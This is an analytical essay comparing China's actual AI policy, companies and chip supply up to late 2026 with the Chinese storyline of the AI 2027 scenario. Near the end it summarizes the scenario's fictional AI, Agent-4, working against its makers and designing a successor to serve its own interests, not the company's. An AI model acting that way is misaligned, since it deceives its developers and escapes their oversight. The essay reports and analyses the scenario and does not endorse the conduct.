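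The government's main AI policy in 2025 was AI Plus, a plan to spread the use of AI through the economy, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August. It aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats these numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts, rather than targets that will be enforced. Local governments have responded. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), aims for more than 90 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2030.

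Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke went further in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of the influential policy advisers in China doubted AGI was near and thought current methods were a promising step toward it but probably not enough. They also read an April 2025 law promising private companies better protection as a sign that Beijing was loosening its control over business, a year before *AI 2027* has it nationalize AI research. They quote the phrase about enslavement to "PRC-mediated AI" that Vance used after reading *AI 2027*, but the argument they dispute is that any regulation would hand victory to China.

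In *Does China care about AGI?*, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution tried to explain why American and Chinese officials think so differently. He suggested that Chinese officials are unsure whether today's methods lead to AGI at all, that they see AI as a general technology like electricity or the internet, which rewards whoever uses it best, and that they don't expect the first country to reach AGI to win everything. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, told a conference in Beijing that once someone proves a technology works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars.

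They differ most from the characters in *AI 2027* in the last of these beliefs. If American AI were speeding up research 25-fold, as OpenBrain's does in August 2027, a country that planned to catch up gradually would fall years behind in a few months. The General Secretary's alarm makes sense only if he expects an intelligence explosion, because a leader who expected AI to spread more like electric cars could wait.

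Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese companies are competing to make models cheaper to run, get people to use them, and build AI into cars, phones and robots, rather than to reach AGI. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, gave Congress much the same account in April, so these are not independent opinions. He told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, and that the Chinese effort he would compare to the Manhattan Project is meant to make the country self-sufficient in chips.

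### What "general AI" means in Chinese

Both sides quote official documents that contain the term 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". The phrase is the standard translation of AGI, but it can also describe any AI that handles many kinds of task, as ChatGPT does. A translator therefore has to guess from context whether an official meant a machine as able as a person or a versatile chatbot.

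| Date | Chinese text | What it contains about general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | National AI development plan | A passing mention of research on its mathematical models and theory |
| Spring 2023 | Record of a Politburo meeting | Stress on developing it |
| May 2023 | Beijing city measures | "New paths" toward it, with support for computing, data and everyday uses |
| Mid-2023 | Article in the *People's Daily* | A definition, and a remark that it is at an early stage |
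| August 2025 | AI Plus | No direct mention |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | A call to explore ways of developing it |

ChinaTalk's Skeptic and Chan both cite the *People's Daily* article as proof that leaders meant something modest. The article contrasts general AI with specialized AI, which does only one kind of job. But the passage Chan translates also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes a system that reasons from one case to another as people do and solves new problems creatively. That is quite close to AGI. The article is better evidence about timing, since its writer thought such systems were far from mature and did not mention superintelligence.

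The Five-Year Plan, which sets China's priorities to 2030, is clearer. In the Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), a passage on algorithms encourages work on agents, robots and several other kinds of AI, and adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". The next sentence promotes general-purpose large models, which it calls 通用大模型. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, concludes that the planners regard AGI and today's general-purpose models as separate things. She is probably right, because Chinese companies already sell versatile chatbots and the plan would not need to call for exploring paths to them. Xinhua, the state news agency, also used "artificial general intelligence" in its English report, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

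AGI is therefore an official interest, but the planners' choice of verbs suggests a minor one. They want China to "explore" AGI, but to implement AI Plus fully and seize the commanding heights in industrial uses of AI. They call for extraordinary measures and decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields. They propose only to study whether to build very large AI computing clusters, whereas in *AI 2027* China starts gathering most of its new chips at such a site within months. Of the Plan's 20 headline indicators, the closest to AI is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent.

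In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one writer noted that the five-year plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in about 140 pages, and inferred that the planners did not understand what AGI would mean. But even a brief mention in the plan can direct a lot of public money, according to the same discussion, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on how well they carry out its priorities.

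### The case that AGI is already a goal of the state

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, 2025), Matthew Johnson argues that the Party's technology planners already treat AGI as a top priority. His best argument is that Beijing can pursue both AGI and applications. Widespread use of AI brings in revenue and political support, and advanced research gives China control over the core technology. This is a fair objection to the skeptics, who rely heavily on what officials talk about most, because officials who talk mostly about factories and hospitals could also want AGI.

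Johnson is less convincing when he finds AGI in documents that do not mention it. He accepts that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech to the Politburo, but thinks Xi's call for disruptive breakthroughs presupposed AGI. He counts the industry ministry's support for general-purpose large models in June 2025 as support for AGI, though the Five-Year Plan later distinguished between the two. He also takes passages about agents and foundation models as evidence that AI Plus in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark.

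Local programs are firmer evidence because they use the term openly. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the creation of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, had been a leading computer vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a national competition that attracted more than 300 teams. In April 2025 Shanghai announced an AGI program whose subfields included robots, scientific research and brain-inspired systems.

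Johnson and Chan disagree about how significant these programs are, and both cite measures that the city of Beijing issued in 2023 to pool computing power, fund research on large models and look for new routes to AGI. Johnson calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan finds that they use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably. Parts of the text support each reading, since the city wanted new research on machines that learn through a body or work like a brain, but also better medical services and self-driving cars.

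The most distinctive work is in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two state-backed groups there. One, led by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with Huawei as a partner, supplies AI to local companies. The other, linked to Peking University and BIGAI, is building a "social simulator", a virtual city where large numbers of simulated people interact. Its developers want it to help officials predict and manage social behavior. They also expect AI to become more intelligent by acting in a realistic world and learning from the results, instead of learning only from text. They give the AI values from the start, partly so that what it learns will suit the Party.

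Hannas and colleagues call AGI a national goal. CSET researchers, replying to American commentators who praised China for concentrating on practical uses, wrote that China had by no means de-emphasized AGI. The Wuhan projects show that public institutions are working toward general intelligence, and the country's main science foundation has included similar simulations in its funding guide for AGI research. But the computing power behind them is small. Wuhan's AI computing center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. An H100 performs about one petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic, so the center's capacity equals about 400 H100s if its figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic. All the city's computing centers together were due to reach the equivalent of about 30,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

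Zhu would answer that his method needs less computing, an idea he sums up as "small data, big tasks". If he is right, chips would hold China back less than the American scenarios assume. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that Western companies have invested so heavily in language models that they could struggle to change course if those models disappoint. But language models have so far kept improving quickly, and the Chinese models that come closest to the best American ones are also language models. The Wuhan work is better evidence that Beijing wants an alternative in case language models fall short than that it is racing to build AGI.

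### What company founders want

Chinese company founders often talk about AGI the way American executives do. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI," using the English abbreviation, so the translation of the term is not in doubt. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the industry now regarded AGI as a certainty, and that AI would then become a superintelligence able to improve itself. Brookings names these two men as exceptions in an industry that discusses AGI less than its American counterpart. They look less exceptional in Chan's own essay, which also quotes the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax on their plans to reach AGI.

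Other executives are less enthusiastic about AGI. Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's strongest AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Huawei's Ren Zhengfei says China is interested in practical problems, while Americans are looking for answers to philosophical ones. Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones, but this is a poor measure of what their founders believe, because the companies have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. At the start of 2026, the four biggest American cloud companies planned to invest an average of more than $160 billion each in that year alone.

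Liang's ambitions do not seem to have changed government policy much. He met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, reportedly to discuss the government's annual work report. As ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out, the report mentioned AI Plus again, along with support for AI-enabled phones and computers.

Qian thinks scientists have had more influence. Many prominent Chinese researchers believe that AI will reach human-level intelligence only through robots that learn by acting in the physical world. Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds a similar view, briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo in April 2025. The Five-Year Plan's list of promising technologies, which includes robots and swarms of agents, closely resembles how such scientists were already describing the path to AGI. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that AGI entered the Plan through academics who expect it to arrive slowly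 and through robotics. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, hawks warn their leader about a fast race in software.

Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced it will soon transform everything. She also warns against judging Chinese labs by the vocabulary they use. MiniMax, which is seen in China as a purely commercial company, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither presented its work as the start of an intelligence explosion, as American companies probably would have.

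Her warning implies that less depends on the General Secretary's beliefs. Chinese companies can automate their research, and have stayed within months of the leading American companies, without his believing in AGI. His beliefs matter more for actions only a state can take, such as seizing private companies' chips or ordering a top-priority theft.

### How Chinese readers received *AI 2027*

People in China could open the AI 2027 website without special software, and some began writing about the scenario within a day. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine Chinese-language items, most of them from April 4 to 7, 2025. Many writers dropped or softened the parts about DeepCent, Chinese spies and the race between the United States and China.

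Three of the nine items left out the rivalry completely. One was the most prominent of the nine, an article on the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper that included a timeline with every event involving China removed. Another was a video of an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander that stopped before a part titled "Race with China". Two more items mentioned China only briefly. The other four covered its role more fully, sometimes with precautions. One blogger called the country "East Big". Another, whose post had 24 views after two weeks, presented the scenario as science fiction, which let him mention stolen models and Taiwan.

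The liveliest discussion was on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where a thread about the forecast had more than 155,000 views. Unlike most of the specialists, the commenters there criticized *AI 2027* itself. Many objected that it cast China as the villain. Some dismissed it as half science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. One, Hu Yiming, questioned its assumptions about how hard AI is to align and criticized its treatment of chip controls. Another took it more seriously than the rest because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well. A blogger on Tencent News joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule, referring to the forecast's line about it waking up in mid-2026.

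The study suggests that censorship could reveal what Chinese leaders think about AGI. If officials came to see AGI as a matter of national security, they might block foreign forecasts more consistently and promote an approved account of China's own plans. If they leave such forecasts alone, they may not yet see a race. The study acknowledges that this is a rough guide. It could not determine whether writers, editors or officials had made the cuts, and Chinese censors worry most about material that could bring crowds together, which a little-read post about AI is unlikely to do.

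*AI 2027* includes a coup against the Party and a democratic revolution in China, and a cautious editor would remove those passages regardless of what Beijing thought about AGI. The sample also predates the supposed awakening by more than a year, so it is useful only as a baseline for later comparison.

### Evidence of an awakening in the second half of 2026

Xi gave AI more personal attention at about the predicted time. On July 17, 2026, he gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li had spoken for the government the year before. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, Ma (2026) took his presence as a sign that Beijing was turning AI from a technology priority into a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

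The speech itself was much closer to the skeptics' picture of Chinese policy. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He praised AI Plus, encouraged open-source development and wanted AI to stay "always under human control". None of his four main recommendations mentioned AGI. But he was addressing foreign guests, and no leader would announce a crash program on such an occasion. Two months later, VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, still found Chinese officials preoccupied with spreading AI through the economy in ways they could monitor and steer.

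A government's actions are harder to disguise than its words. Chan proposed three signs that Beijing had begun to race: importing as many American chips as it could, taking over private data centers, and ending support for open models. In February 2026 he saw none of them. The evidence on chips is the strongest. When Washington offered to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. Accepting fewer chips is reasonable if the contest will last ten years, but it would put China at a serious disadvantage if AGI is due in 2027. Chinese leaders evidently did not share the scenario's timetable at the start of the year.

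Whether China releases open models is a weaker test of *AI 2027*, because China in that scenario also keeps publishing its models until it has stolen Agent-2. China's policy on open models may also be changing. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the heads of Chinese laboratories said in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models, but news reports said Beijing was considering export limits on the most advanced ones. Such limits would suggest that officials had begun to see these models as strategic assets, though a government could want the limits for ordinary commercial or military reasons.

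The strongest evidence of new thinking is an article about an "intelligence explosion" that the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published in November, shortly before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article warned such an explosion might produce AI with aims people had not expected and put humanity's existence at risk. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language about this danger in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Laboratory leaders were also speaking more freely. Zhipu wanted its next model to train itself fully, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

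After the *Qiushi* article, it is hard to argue that the idea of an intelligence explosion has not reached the Party's upper levels, though some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders who grasp how powerful AI could become try to get it first. The *Qiushi* article instead dwelt on the danger of losing control, though it did not call for slowing down. By early December 2026, Xi had issued no public order committing the country to building AGI.

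## How fast China could merge its AI companies and chips

A Chinese leader who decided to race for AGI would still have to combine competing companies and the chips in data centers across the country. In *AI 2027*, this takes China about a year.

### The merger in the story

The General Secretary begins in mid-2026 by making AI companies share information. At first they share only ideas, because they are still finishing earlier work. By the end of the year they are exchanging model weights and dividing tasks among their data centers, so that one site might train a new model while another produces training data and a third runs experiments. By mid-2027 the best researchers have joined a group led by DeepCent.

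The government also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. It contains an enormous data center and guarded homes and offices, where the researchers will eventually live and work. The zone soon has enough electricity for the world's largest cluster of AI chips, but China needs at least another year to get enough chips to use it all.

| Date in the story | New Chinese AI chips sent to the zone | Zone's share of China's AI compute | Size of the zone |
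|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | over 80% | just starting | power in place, most chips still to come |
| February 2027 | at least 80% | 40% | 2 million H100-equivalents, 2 gigawatts |
| August 2027 | nearly 100% | 60% | 5 million H100-equivalents, 4 gigawatts |

DeepCent's group also uses chips outside the zone. It starts with almost half of China's AI compute and has 75 percent by August 2027, including 15 percent at other sites that do less sensitive work. The remaining chips run services such as recommendation algorithms, belong to small scattered clusters, or sit at sites with weak security. A short summary of the story by the AI Futures Project gives the zone 10 percent of the world's AI compute in 2026, but the figures in the full version imply only about 5 percent in February 2027.

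The zone can grow this quickly because China fills it almost entirely with new chips and hardly has to move old ones. Its share of the country's compute is

share of new chips sent to the zone × (1 − 1 ÷ growth of the national stock)

Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and China's share to stay about the same. At that rate, sending 80 percent of new chips to the zone for a year would give it 44 percent of China's compute. If nearly all new chips kept going there after August 2027, the zone would have about 70 percent by the end of that year.

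The plan works much less well if China gets fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output would increase the 1.8 million H100-equivalents ChinaTalk counted inside China by only about half. If few other chips arrived, sending 80 percent of the new ones to Tianwan for a year would give the zone about a quarter of the country's compute. A chip shortage makes pooling more attractive but also slower, unless Beijing takes chips that companies are already using.

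### Why the authors call the merger conservative

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project assumes fast and nearly complete Chinese centralization. It calls this assumption conservative because it helps China, and the paper still concludes that the United States will stay ahead.

The merger is a cautious assumption in only some respects. OpenBrain's leaders are afraid to pause because DeepCent is two months behind, a position it reached with pooled chips as well as a stolen model. Without the merger, they might have had time to set Agent-4 aside and examine it. If AI 2027 overestimates how well China can centralize, it also overestimates the pressure on Americans to take risks.

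The scenarios also assume that merging would help China. A single project could do a larger training run than any one Chinese company could. But in 2025 and 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot each produced the best Chinese model at different times, so the country did not depend on any one team's choices. If one group had chosen a single approach for all of them, a mistake would have harmed China much more.

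### Beijing's power over private companies

The Chinese government has shown that it can make large technology companies obey. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a crackdown between 2020 and 2022. Officials blocked the payments company Ant Group's public share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi right after it listed in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some companies. The government also wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. After that, few Chinese executives would openly refuse an order to share their research.

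A government can stop a company from doing something more easily than it can make rivals build something together. A single regulator can impose a fine, but a joint training run depends on many daily decisions by engineers who understand the work far better than the officials supervising them, and who can cooperate halfheartedly without anyone being able to prove it.

Singer and Sheehan also find that Beijing tends to tighten control when it feels technologically strong and loosen it when it feels behind. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT showed how far Chinese developers trailed, regulators drafted very strict rules for generative AI. They issued a milder version in July, after scholars objected and companies including Baidu quietly lobbied. In *AI 2027*, Beijing instead takes over the companies because they are behind. The pattern is based on only a few years of policy, much of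 it about controlling information online, and a leader who saw AGI as a military threat might well act differently. Still, officials' most recent response to an American lead in AI was to give companies more freedom.

Sharing information is probably the easiest part of the merger, since Chinese developers already publish many of their methods. The other parts would require new powers. The government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the country's most capable tester of advanced models, but Paul Triolo, in Asia Society's reports from the 2026 World AI Conference, found little public evidence that it could demand unreleased models from companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek. He also observed that Beijing often governs strategic technologies through several overlapping institutions instead of one powerful agency. A national AGI project would need someone with clear authority over all of them.

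### Researchers and founders

The AI Futures Project itself wrote that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a military base and banned their phones. It made this point to explain why neither country could fully stop ideas from leaking, but the same problem would arise at Tianwan.

Chinese researchers would have fewer places to go if they quit. Press reports since early 2025 have said that Chinese officials advised leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States and that DeepSeek held some employees' passports. Researchers kept in the country by such limits may still not do their best work for a former competitor.

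Company founders would have even more to lose. The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reported in June that investors had to put their money, about $7 billion, into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, wrote that Liang also led the round. He evidently cares a lot about staying in charge. He might accept a merger under his own leadership, but the heads of Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot would then have to accept his leadership too. *AI 2027* does not describe what DeepCent's rivals get in return for joining.

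### Provinces and chips already in use

Four rival companies, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, own most of China's AI chips. Dean estimates that they own 8 or 9 percent of the world's AI compute, and that China as a whole uses 13 or 14 percent. Much of this compute runs recommendation systems and other products that earn the companies money.

In the scenario, China moves most of this compute to AGI by the end of 2027. Dean expected a similar shift at American companies without any government order, with Google's share rising from about 30 percent to 90 percent and Meta's from about 30 percent to 80 percent. But Google would be using its chips to build its own AGI, while Tencent would be giving up revenue to help a competitor build one. Tencent would therefore have a reason to hide chips, delay their transfer, or insist that its existing products need them.

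Local leaders would have reasons to help the companies resist. Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to Asia Society's reports, writes that Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A province that lost its best AI company's researchers and chips to Tianwan, in Jiangsu province, would probably do worse on most of these measures.

Guangdong's leaders, for example, could not refuse a direct order from Xi, but they would have good reason to argue that Tencent should keep its chips, or that the national project should be in Guangdong. The province had about a quarter of China's core AI industry in 2025, worth more than 300 billion yuan ($42 billion). ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI* (2026) reports that the province's Party secretary visited Tencent's headquarters on October 8, the first workday after a national holiday.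 The province and Tencent want to use AI models in Guangdong's factories.

Singer and Sheehan describe the same rivalry after the national AI plan of 2017, when provinces and cities built research parks and offered subsidies, hoping to become national AI hubs. The rivalry has helped China build a large AI industry quickly and has also spread the industry's people and machines across the country.

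National policy has spread the data centers further. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums up the system with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Since 2022, a program called East Data, West Computing has encouraged data centers in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheaper. DeepCent could still use these sites for separate tasks, as it does in the story, but they would be much less useful for one very large training run.

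The best chips are the hardest to move. Graylin reports that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they use through partners abroad. Beijing cannot ship those chips to Jiangsu, so a company that joined a project there would have to train its next model on worse hardware. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access could change this, because a developer that had already lost its foreign chips would give up less by joining a national pool and might even ask for one.

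### Making different chips work together

Chips from several makers are hard to combine because each kind needs its own software. At the Shanghai conference, Triolo saw large clusters from Huawei and from the smaller Chinese companies Moore Threads, Biren, Enflame and MetaX. Graylin heard that adapting models to Chinese chips takes a lot of engineers' time.

DeepCent relies on the stolen Agent-2 to solve these problems, but a real Chinese project might not need a stolen model. AI already writes most of MiniMax's new code, and Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's chips.

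Scale is the bigger obstacle. Huawei's newest system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips so that they behave more like one computer. Epoch AI's figures imply that each Huawei chip has roughly half the computing power of an H100, so a full system equals between 4,000 and 5,000 H100s. The zone would need 400 to 500 of these systems to reach its February 2027 size, and Huawei did not plan to finish the first full one until the last quarter of 2026.

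Triolo expects the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and laboratories that need entirely Chinese equipment. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba would move gradually, first using Huawei's system to run finished models and for the later stages of training. They would keep their largest training runs on Nvidia chips until the system had proved reliable, or until Nvidia chips became too hard to get. The companies in the story divide their work in a similar way, with different sites doing different tasks. A Chinese project could still run on mixed hardware, though more slowly and at greater expense.

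### What China's earlier national projects suggest

Chinese leaders use the term "new whole-nation system" for concentrating the country's resources on a technology, with the state directing companies, universities and laboratories toward a common goal. The word "new" distinguishes it from the methods of Mao's time, when China built nuclear weapons. His government decided to build an atomic bomb in 1955 and tested one in October 1964, although the country was poor and the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help. It tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years later.

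The weapons program shows that the Chinese state can keep thousands of scientists working on one goal, in secret and at remote sites. But the first bomb took nine years, and the government already owned the factories and institutes involved. It did not have to merge profitable private companies that had customers, foreign investors and competing founders. The precedent therefore supports the idea that China could run an AGI project more than the idea that it could complete one in a year.

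Semiconductors are a closer comparison, and China's results there have been mixed. Beijing has treated chips as a priority for more than a decade, and in 2024 it set up another state fund, worth $47.5 billion. SMIC now makes usable AI processors, but Huawei is still years behind Nvidia. The chip effort has also wasted a lot of money. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker backed by local government, planned to spend more than 100 billion yuan but collapsed without producing chips commercially. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip company, defaulted on its bonds in 2020.

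Making advanced chips is difficult partly because it requires machines China cannot buy. Pooling AI chips would be simpler, since China already has them. But the failures in Wuhan and elsewhere show that when Beijing declares a priority, officials all over the country can start their own projects, spreading the money out instead of directing it to the best team. State support worked better in 5G mobile networks. Singer and Sheehan write that the advances of Huawei and ZTE strengthened officials' belief in state-led development. Even in 5G, though, the government backed two competing companies and did not merge them.

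Beijing could use its influence over chip production to supply a national AI project. Triolo expects the government to work with SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers to decide who gets SMIC's new production capacity. It could then easily decide who gets the finished chips too. In *AI 2027*, Huawei's chips make up 53 percent of the compute China adds in the year to mid-2026, so controlling them would give Beijing two-thirds of what it needs to send 80 percent of new compute to the zone. For the rest, it would have to take every legally imported chip and about a third of the smuggled ones.

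### What had happened by December 2026

China had no publicly known national AGI project by early December 2026, and its leading companies were not acting as if they were about to merge. They were raising their own money, releasing rival models, and listing or preparing to list shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The number of competitors had fallen, but because weak companies were dropping out rather than because the state was combining strong ones. Graylin had seen more than 100 models on display at the 2025 conference and far fewer a year later.

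The government was becoming an important investor. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how state money has reshaped technology funding. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among DeepSeek's investors. The $16 billion is more than twice the amount reported in June, so the two reports may describe different rounds. Graylin calls DeepSeek partly state-owned and thinks its valuation depends on its standing as a national champion and on investors expecting the state to support it.

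Of the real companies, DeepSeek has therefore come closest to DeepCent's position. But the state has bought into it without taking control from Liang, and nobody has required Alibaba or Moonshot to hand over chips or researchers. Many companies do not want the state as a shareholder. Graylin found that those planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can count against them there. Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and a nationalized company working in secret would lose much of that foreign revenue.

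Officials are also connecting the country's computers, but much more slowly than in the story. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) describes a plan, presented in July, to join China's computing resources into one national grid. Its planners expect this to take decades and want using computing power to be as easy as switching on a light. In October, the government opened a national data company in Xiong'an, near Beijing, partly to support AI (China Daily, *New data group to boost digital economy, AI*, 2026). For now, the grid is meant to give many users access to computing power, whereas the zone at Tianwan is meant to give almost all of it to one user. A finished grid might still help Beijing give one project priority in an emergency.

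Beijing's influence over chip purchases is better evidence that it could carry out part of the merger. Yu describes how Beijing uses procurement rules, tax breaks and informal guidance to move state-linked cloud companies and data centers away from Nvidia. The zone would require similar influence over purchases. But so far Beijing has used that influence to build up Chinese chipmakers, not to direct chips to one AI project.

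In 2026 Beijing also blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents. By July, according to Graylin, Tencent was reportedly buying Manus for more than a competing offer from Meta. The government had prevented foreign ownership of a valuable company, then apparently left a private Chinese company to buy it. The travel limits on researchers similarly keep talent in China without determining which employer they work for.

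Beijing has considerable control over China's AI companies, but very little merging has taken place. It can influence who owns the companies, which chips they buy and where their researchers travel, but they still compete with each other. By the scenario's schedule, they should have been sharing weights and dividing up tasks by the end of 2026. Outsiders might not notice a secret order to share information. Redirecting 80 percent of new chips to one site would be harder to hide, because many companies would suddenly stop receiving the chips they had ordered.

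### The American merger

In *AI 2027*, the United States has a plan for a similar merger but hesitates to use it. In August 2027 the White House considers invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president power over private industry, to transfer other companies' data centers to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. *AI 2027* says that if the other chief executives resisted, the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare."

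The plan remains a contingency in the race ending, but in the slowdown ending the President carries it out in November 2027. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors, and OpenBrain buys most of their compute. American companies have about 70 percent of the world's compute, but 20 percentage points of that are too scattered or too important to other users to move. The United States therefore pools about 71 percent of its compute, almost the same proportion as China's 75 percent, in weeks instead of a year.

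The American merger is quick partly because the other companies' leaders agree to it. They negotiate with the President, join the new project and share power over it with government officials. Chinese founders and provincial leaders would also have interests to protect, but in the story the General Secretary orders the merger and the companies comply. This difference matters to the plot because the race is close in 2027 only while China has merged its companies and the United States has not.

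## China's choices on sabotage, Taiwan and treaties

In *AI 2027*, China is still behind by August 2027 despite its merger and its stolen model. Tighter chip restrictions will probably widen the gap. American wiretaps have caught China's last spy inside the company, so DeepCent will have to train its own models. Chinese leaders believe that small differences in AI will soon mean critical differences in military power, and they start planning for the possibility that they lose.

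### Surviving American sabotage

The United States does most of the effective sabotage in the story. Its first cyberattacks fail because Tianwan is isolated, but China gives up compute for this security by leaving chips at poorly protected sites out of the national project.

In the slowdown ending, both countries try to hack each other, and China suffers more. American attacks slow DeepCent by about 25 percent in December 2027 and 40 percent by February 2028. Part of the delay comes from precautions, such as testing each training dataset many times in case someone has tampered with it. Gathering everything at Tianwan let China pool its chips and gave it strong security early, but staff there work more cautiously because a single failure could stop the whole project.

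Nobody carries out the Pentagon's plan for physical attacks on Chinese data centers in either ending.

### Doves, hawks and Taiwan

Chinese officials debate two ways of closing the gap. Doves want to try harder to steal American weights, perhaps by getting people inside a data center. Hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips.

The Chinese doves are dovish only compared with the other faction, since they prefer theft to war but aren't shown arguing for negotiation. China does sound out a treaty in the same month, but *AI 2027* doesn't connect the idea with either faction. Readers see American officials preparing for an AI that escapes control and American diplomats studying how a treaty might work, while the only Chinese debate they see is about which hostile act to try next.

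The hawks' plan would also work slowly. Dean expected the world's compute to grow 2.25-fold a year. If American compute had been growing at that rate and China cut off Taiwan's chip exports at the start of August 2027, the United States would have about a fifth less compute than otherwise by December, when superintelligence arrives in the race ending. After two years it would have almost two-thirds less. China would lose chips too, because foreign chips provide nearly half of the compute it adds in the year to mid-2026, and most of those probably come from Taiwan. A blockade is therefore a poor way to win a race with four months left, though it could matter a great deal in a longer one.

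China does not attack Taiwan in either ending. Its invasion preparations remain a background threat, and in the slowdown ending it considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown.

### The treaty that Washington turns down

China first makes overtures about arms control in August 2027, without success. American diplomats can see how a treaty might work, since large data centers are hard to hide and nuclear agreements offer a starting point, but their government would rather increase its lead. In October, after the press reveals that OpenBrain's Agent-4 may be working against its makers, China joins European countries, India, Israel and Russia at summits to demand a pause.

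In the best-known scenario about this race, China repeatedly asks for a pause and the United States refuses. American politicians who worry about the race often assume that China would be the one to refuse. Vance doubted that China would pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more bluntly on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

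That does not prove Chinese goodwill, because a country that is losing has an obvious reason to want everyone to stop. The story never shows what the General Secretary would do if DeepCent were ahead.

### The race ending

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

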